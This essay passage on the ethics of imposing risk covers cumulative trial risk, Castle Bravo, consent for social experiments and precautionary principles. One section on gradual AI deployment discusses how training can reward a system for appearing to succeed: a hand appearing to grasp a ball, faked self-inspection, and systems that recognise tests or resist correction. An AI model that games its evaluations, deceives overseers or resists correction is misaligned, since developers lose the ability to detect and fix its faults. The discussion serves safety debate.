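The Hudson Institute dismisses this kind of calculation as accurate but insignificant, because conditions change and the risk practically never stays constant. That is a fair objection to extending the sum over centuries. But the risk could change in either direction, and the direction makes an enormous difference:

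| Risk per trial, starting at 1% | Total risk over 20 trials | Total risk over 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth after each trial | 8% | 9.5% |
| Stays the same | 18% | 39% |
| Rises by a tenth after each trial | 44% | Over 99.9% |

Wildavsky expected something like the first row. First models are rarely reliable, he wrote, and people remove the faults as they gain experience. If each trial cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, the total stays near 9.5% even over endless trials:

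1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.009)(1 − 0.0081)… ≈ 9.5%.

More than half of that risk comes in the first seven trials, so the people exposed early bear most of the danger, while most of the benefit from what is learned in the early trials goes to people who come later.

The last row applies if developers make the technology more powerful at every step and their safety measures do not keep up. They may learn a great deal and still face a growing risk. Developers of ever larger reactors or ever more capable software cannot assume the first row applies to them just because they fix every fault they find.

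A good record does not prove that a technology is safe, either. If the risk is constant, 50 trials without a disaster show with 95% confidence only that the risk per trial is below about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 such trials. If each trial used a more powerful version, the earlier successes would be even weaker evidence. People nevertheless tend to take comfort from near misses, as NASA's managers did when space shuttles kept returning safely with damaged seals before Challenger broke up in 1986.

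### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Some questions are too dangerous to test even once. In 1942, while American physicists were considering how to build an atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat could set off a nuclear reaction in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy they released might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread around the world.

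A fusion reaction could spread through the atmosphere only if it added energy to the hot air faster than the air radiated energy away. Hans Bethe soon concluded from his calculations that it would not. The physicists tested the first bomb in July 1945. The following year, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a fuller analysis, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They found that the losses outweighed the gains at any temperature, even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. They also wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so more work was highly desirable.

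Wildavsky wrote of such situations, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." The physicists were fortunate to have good theory, because although the bomb was unprecedented, hot nitrogen and radiation obeyed laws they already knew fairly well. They could therefore investigate the worst outcome without risking it. But theory can also fail. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute much. That error exposed islanders and a Japanese fishing crew to dangerous fallout, but an equally large error about the atmosphere might have killed everyone.

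### Gradual deployment of AI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has defended trial and error for artificial intelligence. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), it argued for releasing a series of gradually stronger systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. It said this would give the public and governments time to understand the technology and adapt to it, and let developers learn from their mistakes while less was at stake. It also said it might change its approach if releasing systems became too dangerous. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it had treated an early model, GPT-2, more cautiously than the model's abilities seemed to require. It now expected continuous progress, and argued that the way to make the next system safe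 was to learn from the current one.

That argument depends heavily on the assumption that each step teaches developers about the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, reject it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that what they learn must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch. They also argue that developers grow modern AI through training without understanding what results. If so, nobody has a theory of it comparable to the physics of hot nitrogen.

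Some critics accept that the first attempt with a sufficiently dangerous system has to succeed, but argue that earlier experiments can still teach developers something about it. They are right that the need to succeed the first time doesn't rule this out. Engineers learn from testing space probes on the ground, and many probes work. But developers also need to know which lessons will still hold for a system that can recognize a test or resist correction, and a weaker system may give them little evidence about that.

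Wentworth is more concerned that developers will fail to notice problems. Developers commonly train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge what a system does and training makes it do more of what they like. One system controlling a hand learned to hold it in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. Wentworth thinks this method corrects visible faults and makes the remaining ones harder to see, much like the executive's bonus scheme. He thinks humanity has survived companies routinely rewarding employees for hiding problems only because wiping out the human species was hard with twentieth-century capabilities.

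A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that it divides the possibilities too sharply into worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. The commenter argued that it may work to varying degrees, and that a method that fixes some problems while hiding others could still make the difference between disaster and survival. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the faults their customers notice, so safety researchers gain little by working on those. This argument is about how researchers should spend their time, and it does not show that gradual deployment will fail, although Wentworth believes that it almost certainly will.

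*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, considers favourable conditions for the attempt. It imagines an AI roughly as capable as a thousand very clever people, already trained to accept correction and shutdown, though imperfectly. Specialists study its internal workings, others set traps to catch it misbehaving, and a wise and cautious person is in charge. The essay estimates a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability leads to disaster, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about what people should be aiming for does. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

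0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

The dangers may not be independent, since a careful team might be better at avoiding all of them. But on these figures the chance of success could not exceed 30%, because that is the chance of avoiding the third danger.

The essay also compares testing the AI to testing a student's algebra. A teacher can watch for cheating, set harder questions and ask for explanations, and each good answer is further evidence that the student understands. A commenter objects that training can reward an AI only for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions, and that faking the search may be easier than doing it. The commenter adds that people who try to measure something hidden through something visible often end up measuring something else.

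The essay makes clear that the figures are guesses, and better methods of seeing inside AI systems could improve them. But it calls an attempt to build a superhuman AI this way reckless and unwise, and claims only that nobody can know in advance that it would fail. To justify the attempt, a developer would have to show that it was likely to succeed.

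## Exposing people to risk without their consent

A trial that will probably succeed still exposes people to risk, often without their consent. Those who are harmed have an obvious complaint, but philosophers disagree about whether those who were exposed and not harmed have one too.

### Risk without harm

Suppose a man puts a bullet in one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the stranger never finds out. Smith (2024) argues in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that the man still seems to have infringed the stranger's rights. A bystander could have used force to stop him, the state could punish him, and no amount of pleasure could have justified pulling the trigger.

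The obvious explanation is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm. But nearly everything people do carries some risk to others. Making toast, for example, has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If it were never permissible to infringe the right, nobody would be allowed to make toast, drive a car or run a railway. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

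One remedy is to limit the right to risks above some threshold, such as one in 500,000. Robert Nozick and Judith Jarvis Thomson both discussed a milder version of Russian roulette that poses a problem for any threshold. If the man first picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, the risk to the stranger falls to one in 600,000. That is below the threshold, but it is hard to believe that this makes the shot acceptable.

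A threshold for each person also ignores how many people are at risk. In an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, only the pond infringes anyone's rights. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that the river option harms at least one person is

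1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

A company that releases a product to the whole world is in much the same position as the man at the river.

McCarthy answers that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement, much as a dying person may take a stranger's medicine without asking. Smith objects that wanting toast is a very poor reason to infringe anyone's rights. McCarthy also discusses Thomson's suggestion that Russian roulette is worse because the man intends to impose the risk. But if his toaster were broken and somebody offered him a slice of toast to play, he would want only the toast, and his act would be hardly better. Nozick suggests instead that roulette, unlike driving or mining, has no value to society and is not a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts that making toast would be any worse in a country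 with very few toasters.

Smith proposes distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. The revolver firing needs little explanation, since one of the chambers held a bullet, whereas if the toaster burns the house down, something must have gone wrong. The distinction fits these two cases well, but it is harder to apply to a new technology because nobody yet knows how it normally behaves.

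In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm finds serious practical problems with both the threshold and the view that every infringement creates a duty to compensate. Holm concludes that, without a good account of the threshold, the problem of paralysis seems to defeat the right.

### What each person could reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test for wrongness without starting from rights. On his view, known as contractualism, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Whether a person could reasonably reject a principle depends on how heavily it would burden her, compared with how heavily the alternatives would burden other people. With risky acts, it matters whether we measure her burden before anyone knows the outcome (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post).

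Scanlon originally measured the burden a risk places on a person by the harm that actually results, however unlikely that harm was beforehand. Aeroplanes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground, and such a death is a far heavier burden than any traveller would bear by giving up flying. A strict version of his view would therefore seem to ban flying.

Johann Frick assesses the burden a risk places on each person before anyone knows the outcome. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick thinks the second vaccine is permissible because it offers every child better prospects, even though about a thousand will die. If doctors knew in advance which thousand it would fail,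 those children could reasonably reject it. Critics find it odd that whether the vaccine is permissible should depend on whether anyone knows who the victims will be.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that measuring burdens beforehand also cannot explain why the victims of a permissible risk should receive compensation. Another difficulty is deciding whose estimate of the risk counts. A doctor who has not read a patient's records may think a drug is very unlikely to harm her, even though her allergy makes harm almost certain. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for using the objective risk rather than the risk suggested by the evidence. This would prevent developers from making a danger more acceptable by failing to investigate it, but nobody could reliably apply the test to a technology whose objective risk is unknown.

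A test that looks only at each person's chances also overlooks the possibility of catastrophe. Imagine a third vaccine, with a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving every child unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving none. Each child's chances are the same as with the second vaccine, so the test treats the two alike, even though the third could wipe out a whole generation. Measuring burdens afterwards does not solve this, because Scanlon's test still compares one person's complaint at a time.

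### A fair system of risk-taking

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also begins with a right not to be exposed to risk, but he says others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, since most people who face danger from other drivers also benefit from cars, buses and deliveries.

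A large total benefit does not justify a risk if the people exposed to it get only the danger. To justify its hotter process, the solvent company would have to do more than point to cheaper solvents. It would have to give the families in the nearest streets a real share of the benefits, perhaps through jobs or lower local taxes. Sharing the danger equally is not enough either. If a technology might kill everyone, the risk could still outweigh the benefits for each person.

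Hansson's condition is more useful than a threshold because it requires developers to consider who benefits. However, applying it requires judging benefits that may be as uncertain as the dangers, and developers are usually the most confident about those benefits.

### Technology as a social experiment

If people can discover a technology's effects only by using it, releasing it is a kind of experiment on the public. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* described engineering this way. In 1994 Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote about "real-world experiments", focusing on technologies with unpredictable risks.

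*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental when people have little experience of operating it. Google Glass, a computer worn like a pair of spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because engineers have run reactors for over fifty years but have very little experience of storing waste that must stay isolated for up to 10,000 years.

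Medical researchers normally need informed consent from their subjects, and Martin and Schinzinger wanted engineers to follow the same principle. Van de Poel doubts that they can. Engineers can rarely identify everyone whom a technology will affect. Even if they could, any one of those people could veto the project, however much everyone else stood to gain, because a chemical plant, unlike a drug trial, cannot endanger only those who agree. Some of the information people would need in order to decide also does not exist until the technology is in use.

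Martin and Schinzinger suggested that engineers who cannot identify the individuals concerned should publish the relevant information widely and seek consent from a group with similar interests and exposure. Van de Poel replies that they don't say whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would give each member a veto, but if a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented.

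### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel instead used the principles behind medical consent. He grouped the rules in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and American federal research regulations under four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. He then adapted the rules to technology.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks and benefits first.<br>2. Monitor data and risks while protecting privacy.<br>3. Be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment.<br>4. Contain risks as far as reasonably possible.<br>5. Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more.<br>6. Stay flexible and avoid locking society in to the technology.<br>7. Do not undermine resilience. |
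| Doing good | 8. Have reason to expect social benefits.<br>9. Make clear who is responsible for running, monitoring, adapting and stopping the experiment. |
| Autonomy | 10. Inform the subjects.<br>11. Obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies.<br>12. Let the subjects influence the experiment.<br>13. Let them withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or ensure that they particularly benefit.<br>15. Distribute hazards and benefits fairly.<br>16. Keep harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it. |

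Democratic approval replaces individual consent. Since a majority could approve something terrible for a minority, the remaining conditions on autonomy and justice are meant to protect the people who lose the vote.

Some of van de Poel's conditions are weaker than the medical rules they are based on. Medical codes require a favourable balance of benefit and risk, but van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can calculate the balance when the effects are unknown. Under the Nuremberg Code, experimenters must also avoid death and disabling injury. Van de Poel thinks developers usually cannot promise this, so he asks them to contain risks as far as they reasonably can. These two conditions alone would allow a project with a modest expected benefit and some chance of catastrophe. His demand that developers scale up deliberately would often prevent that, though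 not with a self-replicating organism.

Van de Poel's sixteenth condition is that developers should avoid irreversible harm where possible and offer compensation where it happens anyway. This works for a ruined building but gives no guidance when the victims are dead. Forbidding every experiment that might cause harm that can be neither reversed nor compensated would rule out the car, while waiving the condition for such harms would exempt the worst ones. It is more plausible to accept compensation only for harms that money can largely make good, and to demand stricter containment of other harms the more people they could kill. That would require an additional rule about how much risk of those other harms is acceptable, which van de Poel doesn't supply.

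He treats each condition as a prima facie duty, meaning that it holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise the conditions with experience. The philosopher Jan Bergen was stricter about reversibility. He argued that responsible experimenters must be able to stop and undo the consequences, and he used the burial of nuclear waste as his test case.

### Who runs the experiment?

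A scientist usually controls an experiment, but once a technology has spread through society, nobody controls it in the same way. Van de Poel accepts that there may be no single experimenter, so he asks for a clear division of responsibilities. Robaey (2017), in *Seeding Moral Responsibility in Ownership*, treats the owners of genetically modified seeds as social experimenters. On this approach, owners have responsibilities for the seeds' uncertain risks, even if someone else designed the seeds.

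Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, examines experiments that escape ethical review. His examples include self-driving cars on public roads, software that tries to predict crime, and websites that show users different versions to compare their reactions. University researchers often need approval before they experiment on people, while a company or police force may run a similar trial without it. Mollen finds no difference between the two that would justify treating them differently. Since universities, companies and public bodies often work together, they may also be able to evade the rules by letting the partner with the fewest restrictions run the trial.

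Mollen proposes that similar research should meet similar ethical demands, whoever conducts it. For this to work, existing review boards would need broader powers, because they mainly protect individual research subjects. Mollen quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which warned in 2022 that many AI projects escape review because they do not count as direct interventions in a person's body or life. A biased facial recognition system, for example, can harm the people it misidentifies, and it also harms everyone's interest in living in a society that treats citizens equally.

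### Castle Bravo

The United States carried out 67 known nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. From 1947 it administered the islands under a United Nations trusteeship that obliged it to protect the inhabitants' health. Its largest test, Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The hydrogen bomb released 15 megatons (million tons of TNT), though its designers had expected about six.

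This miscalculation is a weaker excuse than it seems. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a history written from inside the American nuclear weapons establishment, reports that the designers had calculated that 15 megatons was possible and advised allowing for it in safety planning. It also concludes that fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even at the expected yield. The wind forecast was wrong by only about 10 degrees at the heights that mattered, which was within the normal error, although the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission blamed an unexpected shift in the wind.

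About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Children played in fallout that looked like snow. According to the UN human rights office's *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (OHCHR, 2024), American forces evacuated Rongelap, Ailinginae and Utrōk atolls only after two to three days. They never evacuated Ailuk because the effort seemed too great for the potential health risk, although they knew that people who stayed there would receive more than the permitted dose.

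Van de Poel's conditions help identify what went wrong, apart from the yield. The planners knew that exploding a bomb on a barge in deep water would produce less local fallout than exploding it over a reef, and they used barges for four of the six tests in the series. They placed Bravo on the reef because their measuring instruments required land. They therefore accepted more local fallout in order to learn more, and the conditions do not rank learning against containing the danger. Deciding between these aims is much easier when the experimenters bear the danger themselves.

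The islanders had little influence. In May 1954 they petitioned the UN to stop the tests or, if the tests were absolutely necessary, to require every possible precaution. The United States exploded another bomb the following week, while the petition was pending. The UN Trusteeship Council then accepted further tests on condition that nobody was endangered again. The islanders petitioned again in 1956, and the United States carried out 49 more tests after that. The Marshallese had no vote in the Council's decision, so it was hardly the democratic approval that van de Poel requires.

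The people of Rongelap could withdraw only by giving up their home. In 1957 the American government declared the atoll safe and noted that the islanders' return would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". They went back, but in 1985 they left again at their own request because they feared the remaining radiation. The tests also fail Hansson's condition, because the United States gained information about weapons while it is difficult to see what advantage the people of Rongelap received.

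Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided a $150 million fund to settle all claims from its nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, and the islanders lost the right to sue. Briscoe (2025) reports that the Nuclear Claims Tribunal awarded more than fifteen times that sum, with over $91 million for personal injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage, and that the fund ran out by 2009. RNZ's *Nuclear Claims Tribunal awards compensation to Marshalls atoll* reports that the money was already almost gone when the tribunal awarded over $307 million to the people of Utrōk. OHCHR found that no claimant had received full compensation.

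The American government estimates that it has provided $850 million to the affected communities, including payments made before the agreement. That is little more than a third of what the tribunal awarded. Later agreements provide more money. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands* (2023) describes a planned $700 million trust fund, which the Marshallese negotiator hoped to use for people who had suffered from American nuclear or other military activities. However, OHCHR notes that the agreements do not claim to provide reparations. No payment could give Bikini Atoll back to its people, who have still not returned.

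### People who do not yet exist

The fallout includes plutonium-239, half of which will remain after 24,000 years. On Runit Island, the United States buried radioactive debris under a concrete dome with an unlined floor, and groundwater reaches the waste. The US Department of Energy says that radiation from the remaining fallout is below the general international safety limit. But anyone who lives there in the distant future will have had no say in the tests, and the people who carried them out will be long dead.

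Future people cannot consent to a risk, withdraw from an experiment before it begins or sue those who started it. Governments can appoint someone to represent future people or set money aside for them, but later governments may abolish the post or spend the money. Hansson's condition can still apply, since future people may inherit a technology's benefits along with its dangers. But those benefits are easy to exaggerate when the people who will live with the result cannot object.

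The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a further difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a community that buries nuclear waste to enjoy a higher standard of living. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation and kills thousands of people. By then the policy has changed who met whom and when they had children, so none of the victims would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, they cannot say that the policy made them worse off.

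Parfit thought the policy was still objectionable, and most philosophers agree, although they differ about why. Some say the community should have preferred a future in which different people existed and lived longer. Others think an act can violate a person's rights even if she owes her existence to it. On this view, a woman whose parents met only because the tests displaced them could still object to plutonium in her groundwater.

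The non-identity problem does not weaken the complaints of people who are already alive when a developer makes a dangerous decision. They would exist whatever the developer decided, so each can object on their own behalf.

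## What precaution requires, and of whom

People often have to respond to a danger before anyone has proved that it exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harms before scientists have proved that those harms will occur. The countries around the North Sea adopted one such rule for dangerous pollutants in 1987, and the European Union wrote the principle into its founding treaty in 1992.

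### The parts of a precautionary rule

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) reports that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. Each version describes a threat, states how much people must know about it, and prescribes a response. Changing any part gives a different rule. For example, "Ban anything that might possibly do irreversible harm" is far more demanding than "replace anything that some scientific evidence links to irreversible harm, if there is a feasible substitute".

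The two versions of the precautionary principle that dominate the debate are Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, and the Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote in 1998. Leaded petrol is a useful test of the difference between them. In October 1924, five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales the following May while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The committee had also warned that longer exposure might reveal slower damage, and it had urged further study.

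| | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| State of knowledge | Scientists are not fully certain | Scientists have not fully established some causes and effects |
| Response | Governments may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | People should take precautions, the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof, and those affected take part in the decision |
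| Leaded petrol in January 1926 | Officials could not have cited missing proof as a reason to put off cheap protection, such as a limit on lead content, but they could have let sales resume | Ethyl would have had to show that years of exposure to the exhaust were safe, and officials would have had to compare leaded petrol with the alternatives, including not selling it |

The Rio version is weak. Turner and Hartzell point out that it rules out only one excuse, so a government that refused to act because of the expense would still comply with it. Critics call such versions trivial because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions, but powerful organizations have insisted on something close to it. For decades after 1926, the lead industry's chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, maintained that the industry need not change until its critics could prove harm.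 The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris set up a supposedly independent group that made a similar argument about passive smoking.

### Giving the worse forecast priority

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a more demanding rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, where he told people faced with conflicting forecasts to pay more attention to the bad one than to the good one. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) traces this rule to Jonas's view that the effects of modern technology reach further into the future than people can predict. Jonas concluded that people must act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine what they could lose to discover what they have a duty to protect.

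Jonas's rule depends on one mistake being worse than the other. People who heed a false warning give up a benefit, but believing a false promise may destroy the conditions for human life. A person may risk his own savings on a venture, but Jonas thought nobody had the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, including future generations.

A warning that prevents a disaster also prevents the evidence that would have confirmed it. Jonas wrote that people make prophecies of doom to keep them from coming true, and Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him as saying it would be unjust to mock the "alarmists" afterwards. But no disaster follows a false alarm either, so its absence doesn't show whether the warning was justified. It is fairest to judge a warning by the reasons people had for it at the time.

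Turner and Hartzell object that Jonas does not say how much more attention a bad forecast deserves than a good one. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, objects to Jonas's absolute ban on risking human extinction because every option carries some slight risk of it. A ban that ignores probability would forbid every option and prevent people from comparing their risks. It is more plausible to treat extinction as an extremely heavy loss, so that even a small credible chance of it needs a very strong justification.

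People who always favour pessimistic forecasts also risk ending up with false beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one answer, which is to use different standards for science and regulation. Scientists want the truth and should weigh evidence evenly, while regulators mainly want to avoid harm. A regulator can therefore take a pesticide off the market without believing it is probably dangerous.

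### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

In decision theory, the maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, this is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another yields 15 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though he thinks it is attractive under some conditions.

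The philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrowed conditions from John Rawls and proposed that maximin is the core of precaution when all four hold:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimate would be extremely unreliable.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
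4. The threats are realistic.

People disagree about whether these conditions hold, especially when some need the technology more than others. A man dying of an incurable disease may care a great deal about what a new treatment could give him, while a healthy neighbour cares little. Gardiner could answer that people can at least use the conditions to identify what they are arguing about. He thinks critics of precaution against climate change mostly dispute whether the conditions apply, for example whether the possible outcomes are unacceptable.

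Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When caution requires little sacrifice and the alternative could be catastrophic, many rules recommend caution, so their agreement gives no reason to prefer maximin in harder cases. Another reply, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), argues that the varied precautions people take in navigation match their intuitions better than any single principle does.

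An example from Hansson shows how two cautious rules can conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists don't know why. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink there. Hansson assigns the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. "Regret" here is the difference between a result and the best result achievable in the same circumstances.

| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst result | Greatest regret |
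|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | **−17** | **5** |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | **−12** | **7** |

Under maximin, the choice is to do nothing, because the worst result is then −12 instead of −17. Minimizing the greatest regret means adding the iron. Hansson considers maximin the properly precautionary rule, but other writers prefer to minimize regret because that gives some weight to lost benefits. Gardiner's principle provides no guidance here, since the lake may die whatever people do and no option guarantees an acceptable minimum, as is often the case in hard decisions about technology.

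### Irreversible harm and catastrophic harm

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) divides the precautionary principle in two. Regulators should pay for the option of preventing an irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or likely it is, which applies option value to regulation. They should also take special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic.

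Irreversible and catastrophic harms can occur separately. A dam that wipes out the only population of a small fish does irreversible but hardly catastrophic harm. A collapse of the world's banks could be catastrophic, though economies would eventually recover. Sunstein's approach supports postponing the dam while biologists study the fish. For the banks, keeping options open would not be enough, and regulators would need to make a collapse less likely or less severe.

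Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends the additional precautions partly on the grounds that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Politicians also have a motive to delay when voters would pay for protection now and benefit only in the distant future. Both are reasons to expect too little protection against rare disasters, but neither shows how much more protection regulators should require.

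### Proportion and consistency

Steel tries to combine these ideas into one principle. He first requires that other rules not treat scientific uncertainty as a reason for inaction in the face of a serious environmental threat. He then requires the response to be proportional to the threat, and he defines proportionality by two tests, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that, among consistent precautions, people should prefer the cheaper ones.

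Suppose a country bans an insecticide under the rule "ban anything that might cause irreversible harm". Without the insecticide, malaria may kill people, which is also an irreversible harm, so the same rule would also prohibit the ban. The country could instead require scientific evidence of harm and a feasible substitute before banning anything. It might then ban the insecticide on crops, where farmers have alternatives, but still allow it on the walls of houses in malarial areas.

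Steel also warns that a government could abuse the test of efficiency to postpone a precaution indefinitely, by repeatedly calling for more study of which measure is cheapest. His constraint on inaction is meant to prevent this.

### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, has no quarrel with weak versions. His target is a strong version that calls for strict regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost high. His argument can be set out as follows:

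1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Allowing a risky activity creates such a risk.
3. Regulating the activity also creates such a risk, because people may lose benefits, turn to dangerous substitutes or become poorer.
4. Therefore, the principle forbids both allowing the activity and regulating it.
5. A principle that forbids every option cannot guide anyone.

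Sunstein's examples include a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the existing limit might have been causing over 100 deaths a year, but the new limit might have prevented as few as six. It would have cost more than $200 million a year. Compliance costs can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some economists estimate that every $7 million spent on compliance causes one death, while others put the figure at $15 million or $50 million. On these estimates, the new limit would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse any of the figures, but he thinks they are plausible enough to trigger a strong version of the precautionary principle.

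His claim that regulation brings risks of its own is clearly true in many cases. The assumption that any plausible risk, however small, forbids an action is easier to reject. One reply is to apply the principle only when the evidence of harm reaches a certain strength. Steel finds this insufficient, because the evidence for a precaution's side effects may meet the same standard. Steel's consistency test deals with the problem more directly by ruling out precautions that the principle itself condemns. If a strict arsenic limit drove people to contaminated private wells, the government could look for another measure, such as subsidizing treatment at small waterworks.

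Sometimes no consistent precaution exists. Cancer treatments can cause new cancers, and leaving a cancer untreated may kill the patient. A doctor has to weigh the two risks of death, and telling her to be precautionary does not help. Munthe accepts that precaution always has drawbacks and thinks an adequate theory must include a criterion for when they are justified. This limits the principle, but it can still be useful when a precaution's drawbacks are much smaller than the harm it prevents.

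Some defenders of precaution appeal to the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that banning a chemical is itself an act, so a government would be responsible for any harm its ban does. His answer is much weaker when a developer is deciding whether to release a product, because holding it back usually means failing to provide a benefit, while releasing it may kill people. So a developer can have a duty of restraint even where a government would not be justified in imposing a ban.

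### Bare possibilities of catastrophe

Manson attacked a version of the principle that he called the catastrophe principle:

1. If an activity might lead to catastrophe, for all anyone knows, people must take a precaution that would prevent it.
2. For all anyone knows, that precaution might also lead to catastrophe.
3. By the same principle, people must then prevent the precaution.
4. Therefore, the principle requires people both to take the precaution and not to take it.

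Turner and Hartzell compare this to a well-known objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. For all anyone knows, God instead punishes people who believe for selfish reasons. Similarly, a new telescope might attract hostile aliens, but without it astronomers might miss an asteroid. If nobody has more reason to fear one disaster than the other, the bare possibilities cancel out.

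The usual reply is to count only plausible threats. The philosopher David Resnik judges a threat's plausibility partly by whether it fits with established knowledge, resembles known dangers and has precedents. On his view, a threat can be plausible even if it is very unlikely. Teller's fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere met this standard in 1942, because he could describe a physical process that might cause it. Nobody could describe a comparable process by which cancelling the test would destroy the atmosphere, so that possibility did not offset the one Teller feared.

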